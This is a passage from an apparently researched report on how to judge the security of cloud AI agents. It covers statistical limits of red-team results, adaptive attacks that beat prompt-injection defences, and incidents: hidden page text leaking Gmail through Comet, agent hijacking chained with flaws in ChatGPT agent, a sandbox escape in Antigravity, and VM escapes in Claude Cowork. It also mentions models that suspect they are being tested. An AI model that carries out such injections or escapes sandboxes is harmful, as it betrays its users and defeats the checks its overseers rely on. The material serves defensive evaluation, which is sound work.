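Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% confidence upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

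The browser test of Opus 5 made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, or 1,290 in total, so the rule gives an upper bound of about 0.23%. That is too optimistic, because the ten attempts in a scenario share the same task and web page and so are not independent. Counting each scenario once gives a safer bound of 3/129, or about 2.3%. For the four browser-specific attack types in the 2025 Chrome test, *n* is too small for the approximation. The exact calculation gives an upper bound of 53%, if the four are treated as a random sample of all such types.

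A very large number of attempts may also provide less information than it seems to. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research suggesting that a larger set of attacks can be one attack repeated many times. If a thousand variations on one idea all fail, that is good evidence that the agent resists that idea, but it shows little about how the agent would handle a different one.

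### Attackers who choose their attacks

Both formulas treat attacks as random draws from a fixed collection. A real attacker revises failed attacks and drops approaches that do not work. After finding an attack that works, the attacker can reuse it, and that attack's success rate may be far above the average of any test set. The 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to this attack, because the attack was never in the collection the test drew from.

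*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. By the rule of three, the upper bound on that rate is about 0.4% if each run counts as a separate trial, or 4% if each scenario does. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time.

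Rehberger made only a handful of attempts, so the exact rate is uncertain, but even a few successes would be very unlikely if the true rate were 4%. The two results are compatible, since the firm measured how auto mode handled a set of scenarios, while Rehberger measured one attack that he chose because he expected it to work. A user deciding whether to trust the product with her files should give more weight to Rehberger's result, because a criminal would also choose an attack he expected to work.

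### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how large this difference can be. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from a model. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, generally against fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

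Nasr and colleagues instead ran a loop against each defence, in which an attacker proposes some text, sees how the defended system responds, and then keeps and revises the most promising candidates. They used four versions of the loop. The first calculated improvements from the model's internal values, which requires white-box access, meaning access to the whole system. The second trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success. The third had a language model rewrite earlier attempts, and the fourth relied on people.

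Every kind of defence did badly against the adaptive search. Two defences change the prompt to make the user's task stand out from untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three detectors that screen text for malicious instructions, including Google's commercial Model Armor, let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and a fourth let through 71%.

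The MELON defence depends partly on the attacker not knowing about a hidden check. The search reached a 76% attack success rate with no information about MELON and 95% with full knowledge of its design, so secrecy helped a little, but not nearly enough to rely on.

More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a subset where the researchers compared methods, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while at least one person succeeded in each case, which is much easier than everyone succeeding. People may since have lost their advantage over machines. OpenAI has trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it had not seen in training. Help Net Security reports that human testers succeeded in only a small share of the same scenarios.

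The study has limits that matter for a product such as Duet. Its agent tests used only 80 simulated cases from the AgentDojo benchmark, and the researchers gave the attacker plenty of computing power. When attacking the detectors, the search had access to each detector's confidence score, which a stranger emailing a Duet user would not have. The percentages for different defences cannot be compared with each other, because the researchers followed each original paper's own method of testing. The study tested only defences designed to make a model resist attacks or to detect them, and did not include CaMeL, which does neither.

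The study shows that a near-zero success rate for known attacks is weak evidence of security, because defences with such rates failed once people worked on breaking them. It does not show that a typical product would fail 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that even a strong test cannot prove that a defence is secure. Failed attacks are still some evidence of security if the attackers were skilled, knew the defence and had plenty of time.

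### Whether attacks carry over to new targets

An attack tuned to one test might not work elsewhere. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), checked for this in an experiment published in January 2025. The experiment, described in NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, used AgentDojo and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks.

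The institute and British colleagues developed new attacks using a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The attackers had not practised on the set-aside tasks, so the increase cannot come from fitting attacks to the test cases. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, messaging and banking environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about an agent's environment.

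In a separate part of the experiment, the institute tried each of five harmful goals 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to copying and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. An average over such different goals is a poor measure of the likely damage, so the institute recommends also reporting the rate for each goal. The experiment used simulated tools and only one model, which is now old. It can't be used to estimate today's rates, but it is strong evidence of how much a fixed set of attacks can miss.

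The largest of the three studies, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), covered far more models than the other two. It reported on a month-long public competition with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to break its rules many times.

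That is about 3.4% of attempts, but the paper's overall success rate is 12.7% because the researchers counted successes per session with an agent, and a session could include several attempts. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. For prohibited actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The higher rates for hidden attacks are a concern for cloud agents, which spend much of their time reading other people's text.

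The researchers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. A single try broke 20% to 60% of the rules, depending on the model, and ten tries broke nearly all of them on most models. These rates are high partly because the researchers had selected attacks that already worked on some model. But they also mean that an attacker could reuse other people's attacks.

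The competition used simulated tools, and participants saw immediately whether an attempt had worked. Automated judges first decided whether each attempt had succeeded, and human experts handled appeals. The target was usually a model acting as an agent rather than a finished product with its own sandbox and approval cards. The results are therefore better evidence of how easily text from strangers can mislead models than of how often real users would lose data.

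Gray Swan, which organised the competition, has run others since. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers one in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, they had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the answer shown to the user. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. The extra condition makes the task harder, so the similarity to the previous year's 3.4% does not show that models had stopped improving.

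NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model, but that the models differed sharply in robustness and the more capable ones were not always safer. Attacks that worked on robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. Robust models are therefore the most informative targets for developing attacks, and if a new agent has resisted only attacks written for weak models, that is little evidence that it is secure.

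The type of attack can also change which model looks safest. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single prompts and with longer conversations in which the attacker reacted to refusals. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and about 73% in the longer conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, at about 8%. Cisco tested chat models instead of agents, so the rates don't transfer to Duet, but the results show that a ranking based on one type of attack is unreliable.

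### The developers' reply

Developers can object that laboratory attackers have advantages that real ones lack. Anthropic describes the threat model in its Opus 5 card as "deliberately permissive" because the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and try each one many times. A real attacker usually does not know how a user has set up her agent, and repeated attempts increase the chance of getting caught.

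The evidence suggests that practising elsewhere helps attackers a lot, although the point about knowledge is reasonable. The US institute's attacks worked in environments they weren't designed for. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise in a simulation of a vending machine run by an AI agent in its office, then aimed it at the real one, where GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including cutting a price to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. Anthropic's argument is probably strongest while Duet has a waitlist, because few attackers can get a copy to practise on. Once anyone can subscribe, an attacker can open an account and practise against their own agent.

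An attacker can spread attempts across many people. Suppose someone sends the same malicious email to 10,000 users, and it succeeds 0.2% of the time, which was Opus 5's single-attempt rate in the Gray Swan comparison. About 20 users would lose data, though each received only one suspicious message. The provider has a better chance of noticing the attack, because it can see the same text arriving in many accounts. But its monitoring is then part of the defence, and an attack rate measured on a single agent doesn't measure how well that monitoring works.

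Laboratory results can also make the company's agent look more secure than it is, because models often suspect they are being tested, and it is hard to know whether they would behave the same way in ordinary use. In an Anthropic experiment that Clubic described in November 2026, four recent Claude models suspected a test in 43 to 67% of the scenarios.

Developers also reply that a product has several layers, so an attack that gets past one may fail at the next. If each of two layers misses 10% of attacks and they fail independently, only 1% get past both. Anthropic designed auto mode's two layers on this principle. In the browser test of Claude Opus 4.8, attackers broke 81 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and only one with auto mode on. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a public hacking contest, where about 98% of active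 players solved the introductory task but only about 34% solved the last one, which had a multi-step defence. Such a defence is a real obstacle, but one successful attacker may be enough to cause harm.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and an attacker who knows about both can look for text that passes both. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. Those detectors were fairly similar, so their weaknesses probably overlapped. Auto mode's two layers examine different things and should be harder to fool together, but extra layers do not always help much. When Opus 4.8 operated a computer screen, safeguards reduced the rate of successful attempts only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight out of 14.

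The best way to find out how well the layers work together is to let skilled people attack the complete product. Anthropic's earlier system cards reported live bug bounties, which pay outsiders for successful attacks, but the company was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the July card. By November, Gray Swan was running a three-week public bounty against the software that companies use to run their agents, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), whose publisher co-sponsors the bounty.

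## What outside testers found with early access

A company can let a few outsiders attack its agent before releasing it to the public. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT agent, which it released on 17 July 2025. ChatGPT agent used a remote browser, ran code in a terminal and could connect to services such as Google Drive, so it was the same kind of product as Claude Duet, though more than a year older.

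### Who tested ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) appeared on the day of release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) followed in September and described further work with CAISI, the US government centre, and with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The two documents describe these outside tests:

| Testers | What OpenAI gave them | When | What they tested |
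|---|---|---|---|
| Several unnamed cybersecurity organisations | Not stated | During development | Defences against prompt injection, especially data theft |
| 16 red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety | A pre-release version of the web interface | Before release | Safeguards against biological misuse |
| FAR.AI, a research organisation | Access for 40 hours of testing over two weeks | Before release | Safeguards against biological misuse |
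| UK AISI | Prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and non-public details of the safeguards | From May 2025 until after release | Safeguards against biological misuse |
| CAISI | Prototypes, with test queries from OpenAI | Before release | Safeguards against biological misuse |
| CAISI's agent security team | Early access to the agent, then the released product | July 2025 | Security of the whole agent |

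Most of these testers tried to get dangerous biological information out of the agent. Only the cybersecurity organisations and CAISI's security team examined whether a stranger could make the agent act against its user.

OpenAI published no results from the cybersecurity organisations because it did not want to give attackers a roadmap. This is a good reason to withhold the attacks, but a count of the flaws would have helped outsiders without helping attackers much.

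The closest substitute is OpenAI's own tests of the model, which used scenarios from the red-teaming. In the visual browser, the model ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of cases. It resisted only 67% of attacks that told it to fetch private data and send it out, compared with 75% for Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, running on the o3 model. The tests left out the product's other defences, including monitors and requests for confirmation, so an outsider cannot tell how many of the attacks that got past the model those defences would have stopped.

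### CAISI's attack on the released agent

CAISI's security team used its early access to learn how ChatGPT agent was built, and later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI says that, under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computers the agent could reach during a user's session, and to impersonate that user on other websites where she had logged in.

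At first, CAISI thought that neither vulnerability was useful to an attacker because of the product's other protections. After further analysis, it found that an attacker could get past those protections by also hijacking the agent (using a prompt injection to control what it does). The complete attack succeeded about half the time.

OpenAI leaves out the technical details, but in general the combination matters because a hijacked agent can give an attacker access to a software flaw they couldn't otherwise reach. If the flawed program accepts input only from the agent, a stranger on the internet can't exploit it directly, but a hijacked agent can deliver the input for them. Hijacking alone gives the attacker only the powers that the agent's tools provide, and a software flaw can extend those powers to the underlying computer.

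Specialists who each test one half of the system could easily miss such an attack. A conventional penetration tester might rate the two flaws as minor. Someone who tests only for prompt injection might record how often the agent obeys planted text, without learning that this could give an attacker control of the whole machine. CAISI's team had expertise in both fields and also used ChatGPT agent itself to help look for the flaws.

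The attack also shows a weakness of approval requests. OpenAI had trained the model to ask the user before it bought something or sent an email, and in OpenAI's tests it asked before every financial transaction. But an attacker who controls the browser directly may not need the model to do anything, and then the model would not ask. Duet's approval card sits outside the model, which should be better, but its protection would still depend on whether such an attacker could avoid triggering it.

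OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of CAISI's report, but users had been exposed since the release. OpenAI dates the collaboration to July, so if CAISI also reported the flaws that month, the public product had them for up to about two weeks. OpenAI does not say whether it looked for signs that anyone else had exploited them.

The 50% success rate is hard to compare with the attack rates in system cards because, like Rehberger's result against auto mode, it describes a single attack. OpenAI also doesn't say how many attempts the rate is based on. A 50% rate would be more than enough for a criminal, who could expect to take over about five sessions by reaching ten users in the right circumstances.

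Almost everything public about this finding comes from OpenAI, whose product had the flaws. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), from CAISI's parent agency, the US standards agency NIST, confirms that the work took place and refers readers to the companies' own posts for the results. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same. The two institutes probably would not have referred readers to an account they thought was badly wrong, but neither notice lists the findings, so an outsider cannot check whether OpenAI left any out.

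### Tests against misuse

UK AISI tested ChatGPT agent for longer than CAISI's security team did, and with much deeper access, but it was testing whether the user could get help with a biological weapon, not whether a stranger could harm the user. An agent could do well on either test and badly on the other. For example, it could refuse every dangerous question about biology and still have a vulnerability in its sandbox.

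UK AISI looked for universal attacks, single methods that work across many forbidden requests. It began with the o3 model and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of testing, it identified seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round of findings. By September, OpenAI had handled more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from UK AISI.

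UK AISI could read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual safeguards so that the testers could examine the others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. These advantages make testing much more efficient, but an ordinary user might not have found the same attacks. Towards the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and its attempts set off many moderation flags. OpenAI argues that it would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker by then. It has some direct evidence for this. When it put two days of red-teaming traffic through its normal enforcement process, staff banned every red-teamer active in that period.

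UK AISI found configuration faults that let harmful content enter or leave without passing through moderation, so improving the moderation model would not have fixed them. This result may be relevant to sandboxes too. An agent that relies on a classifier to screen outgoing messages could have the same problem if one route out bypasses the classifier. This is a good reason to test the finished product as well as its parts.

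In its 40 hours, FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some but not all layers of defence. It judged ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the heavy reliance on monitoring could be a single point of failure. UK AISI found more, probably in part because it had more time and information, but it also started on weaker, earlier safeguards, so the two results are not directly comparable.

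Anthropic has had similar tests, also of its safeguards rather than of an agent product. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that Anthropic gave government testers direct access to classifier scores, which helped them refine their attacks. Anthropic also found that long collaborations uncover more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations do.

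### Comet and later tests

Perplexity, an AI search company, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit its Comet browser before launch. Comet has an AI assistant that can read pages and operate the browser. The browser runs on the user's machine, but the assistant's sessions are on Perplexity's servers, so Comet is only partly a cloud agent. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the audit, which took place in April 2025.

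Trail of Bits first mapped how the Comet assistant's tools move data between the user's machine and Perplexity's servers, then used the map to design attacks. In each successful attack, the user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled, and the user's Gmail messages ended up on the attacker's server. Comet had failed to keep the user's instructions separate from outside text. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, but each attack shows that users could not safely ask that version of Comet to summarise an unfamiliar page.

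Perplexity's security lead said the audit helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. But a month after the launch, Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported that Comet still passed web-page text to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams*, Brave showed that an attacker could use text in a Reddit post to take over a user's Perplexity account.

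Perplexity may well have stopped every attack that Trail of Bits reported, but the underlying weakness remained, and another team soon found another way to exploit it. Trail of Bits published its account ten months after the audit, too late to help people decide whether to install Comet at launch.

In 2026, companies again gave outsiders some access to whole products before launch. Meta ran a bug bounty on Muse, and an external firm penetration-tested Duet. Other outside work that year examined only models. The Gray Swan competition that CAISI helped to analyse, for example, left out the companies' own sandboxes and credential brokers. CAISI also tested only models when it compared DeepSeek's with American ones, and found DeepSeek's easier to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details.

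Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against treating a test of one component as a test of the whole system. Testing only the model can overstate the risk, because a strict sandbox may limit the harm a hijacked model can do. It can also understate the risk if a robust model runs beside a badly written credential broker.

Outside researchers can also have deep access to a company without testing a particular product. In October 2026, Anthropic gave researchers from METR, an independent evaluation organisation, the same access as employees to assess risks across the company, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. They may learn a great deal that no user of Duet could, but the arrangement is not a security test of Duet.

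### What a clean report means

CAISI needed only one working attack to refute the claim that a stranger could not take over a ChatGPT agent session in the version it tested, however many other attacks failed. The claim might have been true after OpenAI fixed the flaws, but the fix only removed the known evidence against it.

A clean report means that every attack the testers tried failed, given the access and time they had. The upper bound on the success rate, calculated from zero successes, applies only to attacks like those.

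CAISI nearly concluded that nobody could exploit the two flaws it had found in ChatGPT agent. It would have reported this if it had stopped after its first analysis, but further work showed that the same flaws could be exploited.

Small, unpredictable details can affect whether an attack works. One attack that Trail of Bits wrote for Comet contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the text as fraudulent and ignored it. If the spelling had been correct from the start, the testers would have recorded a failed attack and might have concluded that Comet resisted attacks of that kind. This is a good reason to try many variations of a failed attack before counting the failure as evidence of security.

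Short tests are more likely to miss problems. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers often get days instead of weeks. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper is about testing models for dangerous capabilities, but its reasoning also applies to agents. With more time, testers can design attacks for the particular system, fix mistakes in their own tools and investigate strange results.

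The scope of a test also matters. The cybersecurity organisations that tested ChatGPT agent during development looked mainly for prompt injections that could steal data, and at least two conventional flaws were still in the product when CAISI attacked it. OpenAI may not have asked the organisations to look for such flaws, so this doesn't mean they did their work badly.

The same questions apply to the penetration test of Duet, because "an external firm ran a penetration test" could describe either a thorough test or a narrow one. A clean report would be fairly good evidence that the isolation is hard to break if the firm spent three weeks on the test, knew the design and could run code inside the virtual machine. It would be almost no evidence about isolation if the firm only spent three days attacking the login page from outside.

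### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

A company usually fixes the flaws that testers report, but it can then be unclear to outsiders how hard it would be to find more. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about the agent's biological safeguards, noting that red-teamers found vulnerabilities and OpenAI fixed them.

If two teams test the same version separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough answer. Suppose team A finds 12 flaws, team B finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws.

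Team B found 4 of team A's 12 flaws, or one third. If team B was equally good at finding all the other flaws, then its 10 flaws are about a third of the total, and the product has about 30. As a formula, with *a* and *b* for the two teams' counts and *m* for the number they share, the estimated total is

*N* = *ab*/*m* = (12 × 10)/4 = 30.

Subtracting the 18 known flaws leaves about 12 that neither team found. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

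The estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. If the teams decided that one of the shared flaws was really two separate problems, they would have only 3 in common, and the estimated total would rise to 40, with 21 unfound. With 5 in common, the estimated total would be 24, with 7 unfound.

The estimate is also usually too low, because some flaws are easier to find than others and both teams tend to find the easy ones. Suppose the product has 60 flaws. Each team has a 50% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of the 40 hard ones. On average, each team finds 10 easy flaws and 2 hard ones. They share about 5, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 28, which suggests that about 9 flaws remain, when the actual number is about 41.

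The error gets worse when both teams look in the same places. If both test the browser and neither examines the virtual machine, neither list can include the virtual machine's flaws, and the large overlap between their browser findings makes the search look nearly complete. A company can avoid this by giving each team a different part of the product, but then the lists overlap less no matter how many flaws there are, and the estimate comes out too high. The method works best when both teams cover the whole product with different skills and neither sees the other's results.

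OpenAI didn't publish enough about ChatGPT agent for anyone to do this calculation. It gives separate counts for several groups that tested the biological safeguards, but doesn't say how many findings the groups had in common. It also fixed flaws between rounds, so later testers were working on a different version of the product. A company that gave two teams the same frozen version could publish how many flaws each team found and how many both found, without describing any attack. Outsiders would at least learn whether the teams found mostly the same flaws or mostly different ones.

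### How long a result lasts

Testers with early access often attack a version that the public never uses. The attacks they find may still work on later versions. For example, UK AISI's universal attacks on o3 and older safeguards also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. A failed attack is a less reliable guide to later versions, because any change to the product might create a vulnerability that did not exist during the test.

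When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it had patched all seven universal attacks that UK AISI found, but it had not yet given the institute the updated system to retest. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the patches worked, because the outside evidence was about an earlier version.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with three restrictions that it said it might revisit. Memory was off, so that a prompt injection could not steal anything from it. The terminal could send only simple requests to download images and certain datasets. On sensitive sites such as email, the agent paused if the user stopped watching. If OpenAI later switched memory on, a test from July 2025 would not show whether an attacker could steal memories, even if the model and the rest of the software had stayed the same.

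Some earlier test results can remain useful after a design changes. After Anthropic moved Claude Cowork's main loop out of its virtual machine, earlier tests of the machine's limits on files and network traffic remained relevant. But in the original design, no program outside the machine had the authority to let the agent out, which Anthropic presents as one of that design's strengths. After the move, testers would have to examine the loop in its new position. Anthropic also moved some connectors out of the machine, and testers would have to test those separately.

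A test result can become outdated even if the company changes nothing. Anthropic warns that a connector hosted by someone else can change its behavior at any time after the user approves it, so a test that found the connector harmless doesn't cover changes its owner makes later.

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when any assumption stops being true. For ChatGPT agent, such a statement might have read "valid for this model, with memory off and the terminal's network restrictions on". They also recommend a new review after every major release or serious incident, with automated checks for smaller changes in between. For Duet, Anthropic could begin by publishing the date of the penetration test, the version the firm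 attacked and what has changed since.

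## What similar systems and past incidents can tell

An outsider who cannot attack a new agent can often attack a related system. Developers could already rent cloud agents from Anthropic through Claude Managed Agents six months before Claude Duet opened to its first users. Google's coding tool Antigravity shares a name, and perhaps some code, with the software that runs Gemini Spark. Researchers have published findings about both Managed Agents and Antigravity, but how much those findings reveal about the newer products depends on what the systems have in common.

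### When a finding carries over

A finding about one system applies directly to another only if the component, version, configuration and attacker all match. A test of one credential broker is a poor guide to a broker that another team built. Even if the component is the same, the company may have fixed the flaw or added a new one in a different version. A network filter that works well doesn't protect a user who has it switched off. The attacker in the test also has to start from the same position, with the same abilities, as the attacker the user is worried about.

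An outsider is rarely certain of any of these four matches. Suppose she is 80% confident of each and treats them as independent. Her confidence that the finding applies is then 0.8^4, or about 41%. The matches are probably related, since products that share a component often share its version too, so the real figure may be higher, up to 80%. One clear mismatch would bring it close to zero.

If a control held in one product, all four of these conditions have to match before anyone can rely on the result in another. A failure is useful even when the match is loose, because it shows a mistake that competent engineers make and that testers can look for in the new product.

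### Claude Managed Agents

With Claude Managed Agents, a developer defines an agent and Anthropic runs it in a cloud container. During the public beta in April 2026, Pluto Security created its own agents and sent them commands to explore the sandbox from inside. This approach is a good starting point for testing isolation and egress, because the tester is in the same position as an attacker who has already taken over the agent.

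The researchers limited one agent to a single website. All its traffic had to go through a proxy, a server that checked each request against a list of permitted sites and refused requests to other sites. The researchers then tried to bypass the proxy. When they removed its address from the sandbox's settings, programs could no longer look up any website. When they tried to connect directly, a firewall outside the container blocked them. The proxy also rejected a pass it had issued to a different container.

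The agent had full administrator rights inside its container but could not change these controls, because Anthropic enforces them from outside it. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence about the network restrictions in that version.

Pluto Security called the credential vault the platform's strongest security property. The vault keeps tokens out of the sandbox, as Duet's broker does for connected apps. However, the evidence for this is mostly the vault's design and Anthropic's own description, and Pluto Security doesn't list the vault among the controls it verified. The design is still a good reason to think the vault works, but it protects only what the developer puts there. Pluto Security confirmed that the agent can read anything in its settings, files or standing instructions.

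The default settings were much weaker than the architecture. An agent created from Anthropic's quickstart example could use all eight built-in tools, including one that runs commands, without approval. It could also contact any site on the internet, so it had none of the network limits that had held up well in the test. Anthropic's documentation did recommend a restricted network for real deployments, and tools from outside services required approval by default.

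Even the restricted setting allowed the agent to contact more sites than appeared in the configuration shown to the user. Pluto Security had permitted one site but found seven on the proxy's list. Anthropic had added the other six, including an error-reporting service and a staging version of its programming interface (API). Pluto Security acknowledges that the platform needs some of them to operate. Still, a developer who told an auditor that the agent could contact only one site would have been wrong.

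Anthropic makes both Duet and Managed Agents, and the two handle tokens similarly, so these results are encouraging about Anthropic's engineering but weaker evidence about Duet itself. Managed Agents ran in containers, whereas Anthropic describes a VM for each Duet user. The network result is the best tested but may apply least to Duet, because it came from an agent limited to a short list of sites, and a personal agent that shops and reads the news needs access to much of the web.

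Access to a sandbox also doesn't reveal everything. Pluto Security could not tell whether Anthropic was running a separate classifier over the agent's actions. The model itself refused the prompt injections the researchers tried, so they never saw whether a second layer would have blocked them.

### Antigravity's secure mode

Antigravity's secure mode runs commands in a sandbox, restricts network access and prevents the agent from writing outside its working folder. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that text hidden in a file could still make the agent run an attacker's code. The attack worked with secure mode on and automatic execution off, the most restrictive configuration available.

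The attack bypassed the sandbox because Antigravity treated file search as a built-in tool and ran it before Secure mode's checks on shell commands. The search tool did not properly check its input, so an attacker could use it to start other programs. Google received the report on 7 January 2026 and marked the problem as fixed on 28 February. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* adds that, according to Lisichkin, researchers have found the same pattern in other coding agents, such as Cursor.

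This finding looks relevant to Spark, because The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026) reports that the "Antigravity agent harness" powers it. A harness is the software around a model that runs its loop and tools. Google (2026) also offers this harness to developers as a cloud service with a remote sandbox, so the desktop and cloud products may well share code. Outsiders don't know whether any shared code includes the search tool.

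Of the other conditions, only the attacker clearly matches, since in both cases it is anyone who can write text that the agent reads. Google fixed the flaw in February and announced Spark in May, so Spark would have the flaw only if Google had missed a copy or brought it back. The configuration is also different. On a programmer's own computer, code that avoids the sandbox may reach all of the programmer's files. In Spark, by Google's description, the same code would still be inside a VM created for one task, and the attacker might gain little beyond what the agent could already do.

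Lisichkin's result is therefore very weak evidence that Spark has this particular flaw. But outsiders can use it to ask Google specifically whether all of Spark's tools pass through the same checks or some run before those checks.

### The dispute over Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. Its desktop version on Windows runs code in a VM on the user's computer. The security company Armadin reported an attack on it to Anthropic on 20 March 2026. Anthropic replied four days later that it did not consider the attack a security issue, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). Armadin published its findings on 1 July.

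Armadin began with its own code already running on the Windows computer. It got that code to run as part of Anthropic's application, so the Windows service that controlled the VM accepted the code's commands. The service passed along some settings without checking them, which let Armadin run programs in the VM with full administrator rights and turn off the limits on which sites the VM could contact.

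The phrase "full sandbox escape" can be misleading. Armadin's code went from the computer into the VM, then out of a smaller sandbox into the rest of the VM. It did not go from the VM to the computer, which is the direction that matters most when a hidden instruction has taken over the agent.

In its reported reply, Anthropic objected that the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer, but it didn't dispute what Armadin's code did. The disagreement is about the threat model, specifically whether Cowork's VM has to resist an attacker who can already run code outside it.

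For a private user, Anthropic has the better argument. Malicious software running under her account can already read her documents and send them to a stranger, so controlling Cowork's VM gives the attacker little more. An attacker who instead writes a web page that Cowork reads can't use Armadin's attack without another flaw that gets code onto the computer.

The attack could still matter to a company that monitors its employees' laptops, even if it gave the intruder no new files. Anthropic acknowledged in May that such monitoring software cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's VM, and Armadin raised the same concern about visibility. An intruder who moved into the VM and removed its network limits could therefore work there with less risk of detection.

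Anthropic treated another flaw in the same service as a vulnerability and fixed it, even though exploiting it also required access to the computer. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44470* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes how an ordinary Windows user could make the service create files where that user had no right to put them. Anthropic probably treated this flaw differently because it could give an ordinary user administrator powers on the computer itself. Asking what an attacker gains is therefore more useful than asking only whether the attacker first needs access to the computer.

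However, the catalogue does not settle where to draw the line. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* describes a flaw in Cowork on the Mac that has a catalogue entry even though it also required the attacker to be running code as the user. The flaw gave the attacker lasting control of the VM and access to the folders shared with it, which is not obviously more than Armadin achieved.

Another attack on Cowork began inside the VM, where a hijacked agent would be. In July, the company Accomplish AI showed that Cowork could get out of its VM on a Mac and read files across the computer, including stored keys for other systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that the attack used a flaw in the VM's Linux kernel to gain full control of it, then reached the Mac through a writable connection to the Mac's files. Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes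 from virtual machine* reports that the researchers had shared only one folder with the agent. Anthropic's objection to Armadin would not apply here, because the VM is supposed to contain an attacker who starts inside it.

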